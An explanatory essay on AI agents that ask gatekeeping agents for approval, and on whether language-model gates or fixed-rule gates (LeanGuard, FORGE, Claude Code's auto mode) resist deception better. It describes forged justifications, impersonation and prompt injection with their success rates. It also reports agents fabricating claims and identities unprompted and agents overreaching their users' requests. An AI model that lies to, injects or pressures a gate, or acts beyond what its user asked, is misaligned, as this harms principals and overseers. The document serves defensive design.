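# How AI agents manipulate the gatekeeping agents they petition, and whether a language model or a fixed rule guards a gate better

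## What a gatekeeping agent decides and how petitioners can mislead it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions such as sending messages, editing files, ordering goods or paying bills, and carries them out through software tools. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. As principals hand more of their business to agents, the agents deal with each other more often, and sometimes one must ask another for permission. A gatekeeper, or gate, is the component that must approve a consequential action before it can happen. A petitioner is an agent that asks for that approval on behalf of a different principal. The two principals' interests can conflict, because the petitioner's principal wants approval and the gate's principal wants the right decision, which is sometimes a refusal.

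A gatekeeper can be a language model or ordinary code that follows a fixed rule. People disagree about which is harder for a dishonest petitioner to get past.

### A request for early payment

Suppose a buyer has put an agent in charge of releasing its payments, and a supplier's agent asks it to pay a $40,000 invoice now, thirty days before it is due. Under the guidance in the U.S. Treasury's *Accelerated Payments*, federal agencies should pay a proper invoice early if doing so is in the government's best interest and at least one of these conditions holds: the invoice is under $2,500, the payee is a small business, or the payment relates to an emergency, a disaster or a military deployment. Suppose the buyer has the same policy, with its own interest in place of the government's. The $40,000 invoice is over the size limit, so the supplier must be a small business or the payment must relate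 to one of those events.

The gate's decision then runs through five steps.

1. The request arrives, with an invoice and perhaps a delivery note attached. The supplier's side wrote all of it.
2. The gate establishes who is asking. It looks at a credential, meaning evidence of who the petitioner is or what it may do, such as a signed token or an account identity.
3. The gate gathers facts: whether there is a contract, whether the goods came, whether the supplier is a small business, which bank account the buyer has on file.
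4. The gate applies the policy to those facts.
5. The gate releases the $40,000 or refuses.

Some of the facts in the third step can be looked up. The federal regulation on FindLaw titled *Accelerated payment methods* allows certain payments, including those under a military contingency, as soon as the contract, proper invoice, receipt and acceptance documents match, and code can do that matching. Deciding whether a burst pipe in the supplier's warehouse counts as an emergency requires judgment. The U.S. Treasury guidance even allows an agency head to decide, case by case, to pay before having any evidence that the goods arrived. Real policies mix the two kinds of condition, often within a few lines.

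The gate can make two kinds of error. A false approval grants a request that the gate should refuse, such as a payment for goods that never shipped or to an account that isn't the supplier's. A false refusal rejects a request that the gate should grant, so a small supplier might wait a month for money it should have received today under the policy. A gate could avoid all false approvals by refusing every request, but it would then be useless.

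### Three ways to mislead the gate

The supplier's agent can lie about the facts. A petitioner's justification is what it offers to show that its request is legitimate. A forged justification, such as a delivery note for goods that never left the warehouse, enters at the third step. The gate may then reason without error and still release the money, because it started from a false premise.

Something close to this happened in late 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try out a vending machine run by an agent called Claudius. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. For a while Claudius turned down requests for price cuts and special orders. Then a reporter produced a fake corporate document and fake board minutes to show that the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed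 this on to Seymour, who gave in after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free, as Joanna Stern recounts in the article that To Vima republished. Anthropic and its partner suspected that the model had too much text to keep track of, and it had fewer guardrails than the public version, so the episode is better evidence of how the trick works than of how often it would succeed.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much manipulation raises approval rates. One model asked another to approve a proposal at odds with a data-protection policy, code with a known type of vulnerability, or a research report that strayed from its registered plan. In each case, the second model's written policy gave it grounds to refuse. Instructing the petitioner to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 to 36 percentage points, depending on which runs are counted. Instructing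 it to persuade added 18 to 19 points, and instructing it to coerce, with threats and penalties, added 6 to 15. When the gatekeeping models refused after a threat, their replies identified the coercion 80 per cent of the time and mostly described it as irrelevant to the case. False claims were much harder for them to discount. Some of each gain may come from persistence, since these petitioners could continue after a refusal and those in the comparison runs could not, but that applies to all three tactics and doesn't explain why deception worked best.

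Petitioners can also lie without their principals telling them to. In the same experiments, petitioners told to persuade without fabricating anything made false claims in 57 per cent of their conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, an agent under test there invented identities to press a human software maintainer for approval, although nobody had told it to deceive, and the maintainer refused.

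Lying about who is asking is a different matter, and it enters at the second step. An impostor writes in the supplier's name, with a stolen or counterfeit credential, and asks for the $40,000 to go to a new account. (A failure to establish identity let hackers take over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support chatbot, by the count in Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*.)

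A genuine credential settles less than one might hope, though. Google's Agent Payments Protocol protects payment mandates with cryptographic signatures, so that nobody can alter them after approval. The attacks in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) work on what the agent reads before it signs, and they yield mandates with valid signatures for things the user did not want. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, found much the same with false claims. They had a coding agent choose between two software packages when the description of one contained a false sentence about the other. The agent picked the liar's package 72 times out of 72, and still 69 times out of 72 when that package carried a valid signature. In half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the sentence, although a signature only ties the package to its publisher. (Other models varied a great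 deal: across thirteen more agents the lie worked in about half of all decisions, with individual models anywhere from never to almost always.)

The remaining route is adversarial text, which attacks the gate through the wording of the request. Its best-known form is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. The article explains that a language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In the payment example, the hidden line might be in the invoice's notes field. It enters with the request, at the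 first step, and takes effect when the gate reads for facts or applies the policy.

How often this works depends heavily on the model and on the planted text. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that text planted in documents that models read for industrial tasks, such as customs classification, succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1 per cent). For procurement the figure was 62.8 per cent. In one scenario of *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an agent assessed vendors and the attacker controlled a single questionnaire answer. The attack succeeded in 0 of 15 attempts against Anthropic's Opus, 0 of 15 against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 7 of 15 against Google's Gemini. The agent's role was the same each time, so a single success rate for language models would not be very informative here.

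There is no sharp line between adversarial text and forged justification. In an example from *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter removed nearly all of an ordinary planted instruction from what the agent read, and the attack failed. The same filter let through a plausible false bill, which had the same aim but contained no explicit instruction, and the agent paid it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two. In its terms, an agent has instruction integrity if each of its actions traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. It has judgment integrity if hostile material that it must read to do its job cannot sway its decisions. A hidden command in the invoice attacks instruction integrity, while a flattering or false account of the supplier's situation attacks judgment integrity and contains no command for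 a filter to detect.

### What a gate is worth

A gate that every harmful action must pass changes how the weaknesses of a group of agents combine. Suppose the buyer runs five agents, any of which can send money, and that they comply with a harmful request with probability 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 per cent. If they fail independently, the chance that all five refuse is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.581,

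so an attacker who tries every one of them succeeds 41.9 per cent of the time. That is worse than the worst agent alone.

Suppose four of the agents lose the power to pay, and the 1 per cent agent approves or rejects whatever they agree to. At least one of the four complies 41.3 per cent of the time, and the gate approves one in a hundred of those requests. Harm falls roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.4 per cent, without any of the agents becoming better at its job.

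The whole gain depends on that one agent's approval rate. If a petitioner manipulates the gate into approving 60 per cent of the harmful requests it receives, harm rises to 0.60 × 41.3, or about 25 per cent.

The assumption that the gate and the other agents fail independently is optimistic. Seymour Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes to the two agents running on the same underlying model. If every request that fools the gate also fools the other agents, harm in the example rises from 0.4 to 1 per cent. That is the maximum, because an unmanipulated gate approves only 1 per cent of harmful requests. With the manipulated gate, the greatest possible overlap would raise harm from 25 to 41 per cent, and the gate would stop nothing that the other agents let through.

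A careful agent in the right position can also be misled by the information it receives. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had strong models answer questions from a store of files that contained planted forgeries. The strong models adopted the false answer in 2 of 1,080 trials when they read the files themselves. When they relied on a cheaper model's report of the files, they adopted it in 20, 44 and 75 trials out of 180 in set-ups with two commercial coding products, and in 553 out of 900 in Wang and Mannby's own test system. Those comparisons use forgeries that a strong model catches. Another kind of forgery misled the strong model in OpenAI's Codex in 172 of 180 trials without any delegation. Explicit instructions planted in the files failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, and the attacks that succeeded looked like records.

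So if the buyer's gate relies on another agent's summary of the delivery note, its 1 per cent may be wrong. A summary can omit a claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and whether anyone checked it. In one of Wang and Mannby's set-ups, the strong model noticed the forged file's missing provenance in all 180 trials when it opened the file itself, while the cheaper model mentioned the problem in its report in only 96. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, describes a general pattern in which each step can look valid on its own and the violation becomes clear only to someone who traces provenance and authority across the whole run.

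### Strictness and resistance

A gate's strictness is how rarely it approves requests, and its resistance to manipulation is how little a deceptive petitioner can change that rate. People tend to infer resistance from strictness, but a strict gate can still be easy to manipulate. The gate in the calculation approves 1 per cent of harmful requests from clumsy attackers but 60 per cent from a skilled liar. A laxer gate might approve 10 per cent of the harmful requests that reach it, however cleverly the petitioner presents them. The strict gate is ten times better than the laxer one against clumsy attackers, with 0.4 per cent harm compared with 4.1 per cent, but six times worse against a skilled liar.

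It is easy to misjudge how strict a gatekeeping agent is by looking only at its refusals. Anthropic reports that Seymour Cash, in the company's offices, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but granted about eight times as many, a refusal rate of roughly one in nine.

For resistance, Qu and colleagues supply a condition that one can write down. Let q be the question put to the agent, d the outside material it has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be anything an adversary adds to d that does not change the correct answer. Judgment integrity then requires, for every such δ,

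J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the addition in it. For the payment gate, q is whether the policy permits early payment and d is the supplier's request with its attachments. Urgent or flattering language around the request should leave the decision where it was.

A forged delivery note is a harder case. It doesn't change the correct answer either, since the goods still have not arrived, but a gate that has only the petitioner's own papers may be unable to detect that. It could meet the condition for resistance only by checking a source the petitioner does not control, or by giving the petitioner's papers no weight. A gate that refuses every request meets the condition trivially, so a measure of resistance is informative only alongside the rate of false refusals. Separating resistance from strictness requires testing the gate on the same bad request twice, once presented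 honestly and once deceptively.

### Rules, judgement, or some of each

A rule-based check is ordinary code that compares fixed fields of the request with a written policy. For the $40,000, it would check whether the supplier is on a list of small businesses, whether the contract, invoice and receipt match, and whether the account number is the one on file. It ignores the supplier's prose, so persuasive wording and hidden commands have no effect. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a gate like this, which sends a structured request to an external service and always obeys the yes or no it receives. If the gate blocks an action, the agent's model learns only that the step failed, so it cannot use refusals to work out the policy's limits. However, the check can use only the fields it has. A forged receipt in the buyer's records will match, and there is no field for an emergency that nobody foresaw.

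A model gate is a gatekeeper in which a language model reads the request and decides. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes one that guards a computer against the coding agents working on it. The model receives the user's task, the agent's stated rationale, the current action and the requested access. In a single call, it allows or denies the access and gives a one-sentence reason. A model gate is attractive because it can answer the same access request differently for different tasks. A payment gate of this kind could read and assess the supplier's letter about the burst pipe. But both the letter and the rationale come from the petitioner. A confused deputy, an old term in computer security, is a component with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully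 remove the risk.

Views on who should decide the supplier's request fall broadly into three groups. The first favours fixed rules, because nobody can persuade code to make an exception. David C leans towards this view when he recommends deterministic safeguards, which contain no language model, to limit what a system can do. The second favours a model, because policies contain words like "emergency" that need interpreting. The third would have a model interpret the request and code control what may happen as a result. People who hold these views disagree about whether a model can discount a claim it cannot verify, whether the gate correctly identifies who is asking, and whether a model can read hostile text without obeying it. They also disagree about how often rules miss requests they should block or block requests they should allow, and about how each kind of gate performs when a refused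 petitioner tries again.

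## The case for deciding by fixed rules

Advocates of fixed rules point out that the supplier's agent writes the invoice, the covering letter and the notes field, and can make them as moving, official-looking or devious as it likes. If the code that decides never takes that prose as an input, nothing in the prose can change the decision. This is an old position in computer security, and most of the argument for it comes from work that predates language models by half a century.

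### The reference monitor

In 1972 the U.S. Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972) pointed out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that a malicious user who could write programs might try to take over the operating system that was supposed to restrain him. Commercial systems of the time could not withstand such an attack, because their designers had expected only accidents.

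Anderson also argued that a failed break-in does not prove a system secure. "Tiger teams" had been trying to break into supposedly secure systems, and every known team had succeeded, but a failure would only have left the system's security unknown. The same reasoning applies to a model gate. Anthropic's Opus withstood all 15 attempts in the vendor assessment described earlier, but attacks that succeed 18 per cent of the time would still fail 15 times in a row about one time in twenty, and an attacker can also try other attacks.

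The study proposes a reference monitor, a single component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource against a record of who may do what. It must meet three requirements.

- It is always invoked. No route to the resource goes around it. For the $40,000 invoice, the bank must accept instructions only from the gate. If some other agent in the accounts department also holds the bank password, the supplier's agent can petition that one instead.
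- It is tamper-proof. Nobody whom it restrains can alter the program, its rules or the records it relies on.
- It is small enough to verify. Someone can examine all of it and establish that it does what it should.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned similar ideas into general design principles. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Fail-safe defaults mean that the gate refuses a request unless a rule grants it. The paper also advises keeping the protection mechanism as small and simple as possible.

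A system can send every request through a model gate as easily as through any other program. Advocates of fixed rules think a model fails the other two requirements, that a gate be tamper-proof and that it be verifiable. Its decision depends on text that the petitioner partly wrote, and because a model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data, writing to it is close to tampering with it. It also can't be verified, because nobody can examine a network with billions of parameters and establish how it will answer every possible request.

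Conventional software often falls short of this standard too. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) observed that simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive", while other principles from the 1975 list became routine.

### From a request to a verdict

Several recent systems put a reference monitor between an AI agent and its tools. In outline, they work like this.

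1. The agent sends a structured request, such as "pay", with an invoice number, an account number and an amount.
2. Code outside the model intercepts the request and checks the type of each field. The amount must be a number and the invoice number must have the right form. A covering letter either has no field or has one that no rule uses.
3. The code looks up the facts it needs in records that the petitioner does not control.
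4. A policy engine, which is a separate program, evaluates the written rules on those fields and facts.
5. The action runs only if the engine returns "allow". A refusal, a missing value or a crash all have the same effect, which is that nothing happens.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built such a gate around Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules from Amazon Web Services. Their argument for the fourth step is that an attacker cannot "convince" the security layer to ignore the rules, because the rules sit outside the text that the model takes in.

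*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats the agent's request as untrusted and takes its own snapshot of the database before deciding. A note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect, because the system checks for a record of the agreement.

Code that is meant to refuse on errors must be written carefully. Suppose a rule requires that the supplier not be on a fraud list, and the list fails to load. Careless code treats the list as empty, finds no match and approves the payment. Sankar and colleagues therefore distinguish a condition that is false from one that the code could not evaluate. LeanGuard refuses whenever it cannot evaluate a relevant condition, so missing evidence can't satisfy a requirement that something not be true.

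### A written policy for the $40,000

The buyer in the running example might adopt the following policy. The $2,500 limit and the grounds for early payment come from the guidance described earlier, and the other thresholds are invented.

```
Pay an invoice only if all of these hold:
1. The supplier is on the approved list.
2. The account is the one on file for that supplier.
3. An open purchase order and a warehouse receipt
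   match the invoice.
4. The amount equals the invoice total and is at most $50,000.
5. The invoice is due, or it is under $2,500,
   or the supplier is on the small-business register,
   or an employee has recorded an emergency for this order.
6. If the amount is over $10,000, a second employee has
   approved this invoice, account and amount, and nobody
   has used that approval before.
If any value is missing or unreadable, refuse.
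```

Suppose the supplier is honest. Its agent asks for $40,000, payable to the usual account, and attaches a letter about the burst pipe. The gate ignores the letter. The first five lines hold because the supplier is on the approved list and the small-business register, the account is right, the order and receipt match, and the amount is under the limit. Line 6 fails because nobody has approved a payment of this size yet. The gate refuses the request and reports which line failed. The purchasing manager sees the invoice, account and amount on a screen that only the buyer controls, and confirms them. When the agent sends the request again, all six lines hold, and the gate releases the money and marks the approval as used.

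Suppose an impostor sends the request in the supplier's name with a new bank account. The impostor attaches a polished letter claiming that auditors have frozen the old account and that the finance director agreed to the change by telephone this morning. The notes field contains a hidden line telling any model that reads it to mark the invoice as approved. Line 2 fails because the new account doesn't match the one on file. Line 6 also fails because neither the letter nor the hidden line creates a record of approval. Even if the manager had already confirmed the honest request, that approval would name the old account. Rewriting the letter would not change any value that the six lines use.

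A check like this one meets the previous section's condition for judgment integrity whenever the adversary adds only prose, and no experiment is needed to show this.

LeanGuard handles approvals much as line 6 does. Each confirmation works once and covers one exact action, including its details and the state of the records at the time. LeanGuard also reserves an action before running it, so a duplicate request can't get through while the first payment is still pending.

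The policy doesn't require the code to recognise an emergency. An employee decides whether the burst pipe counts and records the answer, and line 5 checks for the record. Saltzer and Schroeder had a word, "prescript", for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that thereby makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. On this view judgment belongs with a person whom the petitioner can't reach through the request form. (The petitioner may of course telephone that person, which is a different problem and a much older one.)

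### Rules about what happened before

Suppose the supplier delivers in five lots and bills $8,000 for each. The buyer pays $40,000 without a second approval, because no single invoice is over $10,000 and line 6 checks each request separately. To require a second approval in this case, line 6 has to add each invoice to what the buyer has already paid on the same order.

Some policy engines cannot enforce rules about the order of events on their own. Cedar is stateless, so it judges each request without a memory of earlier ones, and Mondl and colleagues list such rules as future work. Other systems keep the history and let rules refer to it. The most general treatment is FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

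FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE collects everything upstream of it and evaluates the policy on the result. The policies are in Datalog, a database language in which a rule can refer to itself. A simple set of provenance rules reads, in English:

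- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Refuse to send an outside email that is tainted and carries a secret.

Because the definitions are recursive, the label stays with the information however many times agents summarize it or pass it on. An agent may read an outsider's document and a secret file, but it may not send the email that results from both.

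Palumbo and colleagues tested this with a forged justification. They asked an agent to summarise a document containing a fake notice that the company's security chief had pre-approved sending its merger plans to an outside auditor. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, and its instructions forbade leaking such files. With only those instructions, it sent the plans in all five trials. Under the provenance rules, it tried six times over five trials, and FORGE blocked every attempt. Five trials with one planted notice are weak evidence of how gullible models are in general. The wording of the notice did not affect the rules, because they contain no term for "pre-approved", but they did depend on the document being correctly labelled as untrusted.

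FORGE can also check approvals. In another test, five agents worked together to answer questions about drug side effects, and each needed a supervisor's approval to query a U.S. government database of drug labels. FORGE allowed a query only if an approval lay upstream of it in the same agent session, so approvals from earlier sessions did not carry over. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They reached the right answer in all 15 trials either way, but the average run took 67 seconds with FORGE instead of 59 because agents had to go back and ask for approval.

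Fixed rules can also check the order of events. For coding agents, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule that blocks the publication of code unless it has passed a security scan since its last edit. A payment policy could similarly require the second approval to come after the latest change to the supplier's bank details, which would block payment to a fraudster who gets an approval and then changes the account.

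In Datalog, any fact the engine cannot derive counts as false, so a missing arrow in the graph can cause two kinds of error. A rule that refuses tainted emails will let one through if the graph lacks the arrow that would have tainted it. A rule that permits an action only when an approval is upstream will instead refuse an approved action if the arrow is missing. That is a good reason to follow the 1975 advice and write permissions rather than exclusions wherever the policy allows it.

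The other limitation is that FORGE lets a rule call a language model. One of its example policies uses a model to judge whether a reply about someone's availability reveals private reasons for their absence. Palumbo and colleagues call that check inherently probabilistic and say that its error rate under attack is an open problem. Once a policy contains such a check, wording can affect the outcome again. The argument in this section therefore covers only rules that ordinary code can evaluate.

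### What LeanGuard proved and measured

An engine that evaluates rules is itself a program and may have bugs, which is where the third requirement, verifiability, comes in. LeanGuard's policies are in Lean 4, a programming language in which one can also state theorems and have a computer check the proofs. A policy has three kinds of rule. Permits name the actions that are open to authorization at all, requirements add conditions, and forbids block an action outright. LeanGuard's decision is then

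allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ E,

where the p's, r's and f's are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply, and E means that every relevant part evaluated without error. In words, at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and nothing went wrong in checking. In the payment policy, a permit would cover the action "pay an invoice" and the six lines would be requirements. Rules can also refer to the past, through operators for "at the previous relevant event", "at some earlier time" and "continuously since".

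Sankar and colleagues proved that the running code returns "allow" only when the history satisfies this formula under a separately defined logic. The computer checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so they don't delay individual requests.

They then tried LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company, each with a written policy. They wrote 45 rules, in 583 lines of Lean, to cover the parts of those policies that a tool-level check can enforce. Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. In one condition LeanGuard only refused, and in another it also told the agent which rule had failed and gave a hint.

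| | No guard | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard, refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes flagged by a judge model | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The count of 33 is a minimum because a replay of the unguarded runs could not check whether customers had consented. LeanGuard releases only what its policy allows, so the zeros were guaranteed whatever the agents did. The task completion figures are more informative. Completion fell by a statistically significant 3.8 points with bare refusals. With feedback it fell by 1.8 points, which was not significant, although the effect ranged from a gain of 4.4 points for one model to a loss of 6.5 for the largest.

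Results were better with different rules and models. When FORGE enforced rules for the same airline and shop, the average success of three much stronger models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. An agent whose mistake is blocked can still go on to do the right thing, which may be why the airline gains were concentrated in tasks where FORGE had blocked something.

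These results don't show how well the gate resists skilled deception, because the 33 forbidden calls were mostly blunders, such as changing an account before looking it up. LeanGuard faced deliberate attacks on a second benchmark, DTap. In its telecom tasks, instructions planted directly in the prompt succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time without LeanGuard and 2.4 per cent with it, while agents completed about 75 per cent of legitimate tasks either way. But those agents were permitted only to read records, so LeanGuard never had to distinguish legitimate payments from illegitimate ones. In other DTap domains, where legitimate tasks required changes, most of those tasks failed. The claim that persuasion cannot change a rule's decision rests on how the gate works, and the experiments add little support.

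### The guarantee and its two conditions

A correctly built rule-based check never approves a request that the written policy forbids, provided its inputs are true and, as with any gate, it is always invoked. This guarantee doesn't cover false refusals. No one can guarantee the same of a model gate; the most anyone has is its success rate against the attacks people have tried.

Advocates of a model's judgement object that the proofs cover only "the policy as written". If the buyer forgets line 2, the gate will pay any account, and the proofs will still go through. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft their rules, then corrected the draft by hand, and they say the proofs catch no errors or omissions in that step. They audited the 88 episodes that the judge model had flagged despite LeanGuard and its feedback, and found that some broke requirements that no rule covered, such as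 not handing a customer to a human too early. A model given the whole policy might catch such a case.

Supporters of both other views can challenge the condition "given true inputs". A forged warehouse receipt in the buyer's own records satisfies line 3, and a thief with the purchasing manager's login satisfies line 6. In the τ²-bench runs, a model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. LeanGuard had to accept those records. FORGE's airline rules take the customer's reason for cancelling from the conversation, and some τ²-bench customers try to get round the policy by calling an accidental booking a "change of plans". When a rule depends on a fact like that, the petitioner's prose can still affect the decision by changing the rule's input. People who would divide the decision between model and code argue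 that this is the normal case, because most requests arrive as documents and something has to turn them into fields.

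## The case for a model's judgement

A request to pay an invoice is narrow, because the buyer can specify the permitted supplier, account and amount in advance. A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a developer's computer, can ask to run any command, including one that starts programs nobody has reviewed. People who favour a model gate argue that no list of fields will cover such open-ended requests, so the gate has to work out what the command would do and whether that falls within what the user wanted.

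In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the standard command. In one project the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another, a line in the build script makes it delete the source code and its history. A rule that matches the text of the command must treat both cases alike. A ban on deleting source code would not solve the problem either, since another user may have asked for that. Many of the security rules that developers write for their agents, such as "never commit secrets", also depend on content or meaning, which built-in permission patterns cannot express (*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, 2026).

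The argument also depends on what a model gate would replace. For coding agents, the alternative has mostly been a developer clicking "approve", or a rule the same developer wrote to avoid approval prompts.

### Tired people and loose rules

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands.

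Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode, the model gate in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode refused 937 of them, or 89 per cent. In 800 cases only auto mode refused, in 6 only the tester did, and in 110 neither did. The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

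These people were not working on their own projects, and a developer guarding her own code might be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode wrongly refused requests in this experiment, so part of its score may come from strictness. Even so, lack of motivation seems unlikely to explain most of a 75-point gap, and the decline over a session is what fatigue would cause.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But people choose their own mode, perhaps based on the work they are doing, and a model graded the sessions.

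Fixed rules also work poorly when ordinary users write them. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed every shell command and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can run any other command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Either way, roughly half or more of the rule-writers had written a rule that restricts almost nothing.

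OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed every command that began with the word "python".

The person who wrote the six-line payment policy thought about bank accounts, receipts and missing data, while most of the rules on developers' machines were written by people who wanted to get on with their work. A rule that allows every Python script is immune to persuasion, but it also lets a petitioner run any Python script without having to persuade anyone.

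### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. It became the default on most individual and team subscriptions in August, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

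1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed by a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends the broad rules, such as blanket permission for Python, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run at once, because the user can review and reverse them through version control.
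3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model whose only job is to allow or block. This includes shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the handing of work to another agent.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same material again and is told to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Anthropic chose this arrangement because reasoning about every command would be slow and expensive, while relying on the quick answer alone would block too many actions.

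The model's instructions are in English and have a fixed part and a part that users can edit. The fixed part tells the model to judge an action by what it would do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should assess the script, even if the command that runs it looks harmless. The model should also treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The editable part lists which systems the user trusts, more than twenty kinds of action to block, and some exceptions. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, that the model should refuse even if the user asked for them.

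In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Under its instructions, the classifier should block the deletion because the user never named the job and it might belong to someone else. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and can look for a safer way to proceed, until it reaches a limit on refusals.

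### Withholding the agent's prose

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. For separate reasons, it does not receive the agent's prose or the results of the agent's earlier actions, such as the contents of a file the agent has read.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier because the agent could use it to argue for a bad action. It might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that the files were certainly its own, and the classifier might believe it. *AgentBouncer* instead gives its model the agent's stated rationale.

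Results are where hostile text usually enters. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to some address, and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the page, but it does receive the proposed action, and the user never asked for passwords to go anywhere. (A separate program scans results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if they look like prompt injection.)

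In effect, Anthropic has borrowed the main idea behind fixed rules, which is to keep persuasive text away from the gate. The agent's prose or a hostile web page can still influence which action the agent proposes, but the gatekeeper doesn't read either when deciding whether to allow it.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or results, so if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because the alternatives did worse in its tests. Adding the agent's messages and results reduced performance on a set of real cases in which the agent had overreached. A version that saw neither these nor the user's messages gave the fewest false approvals, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

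### Permission that did not cover the action

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions in March 2026. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside, many of them disguised.

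| | False refusals, 10,000 real calls | False approvals, 52 overreaching actions | False approvals, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The classifier blocks about 40 of the 10,000 ordinary calls with both stages, and would block about 850 with the first stage alone. The second stage therefore makes it much more useful, but reasoning also turns some correct refusals into approvals. The 17 per cent is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

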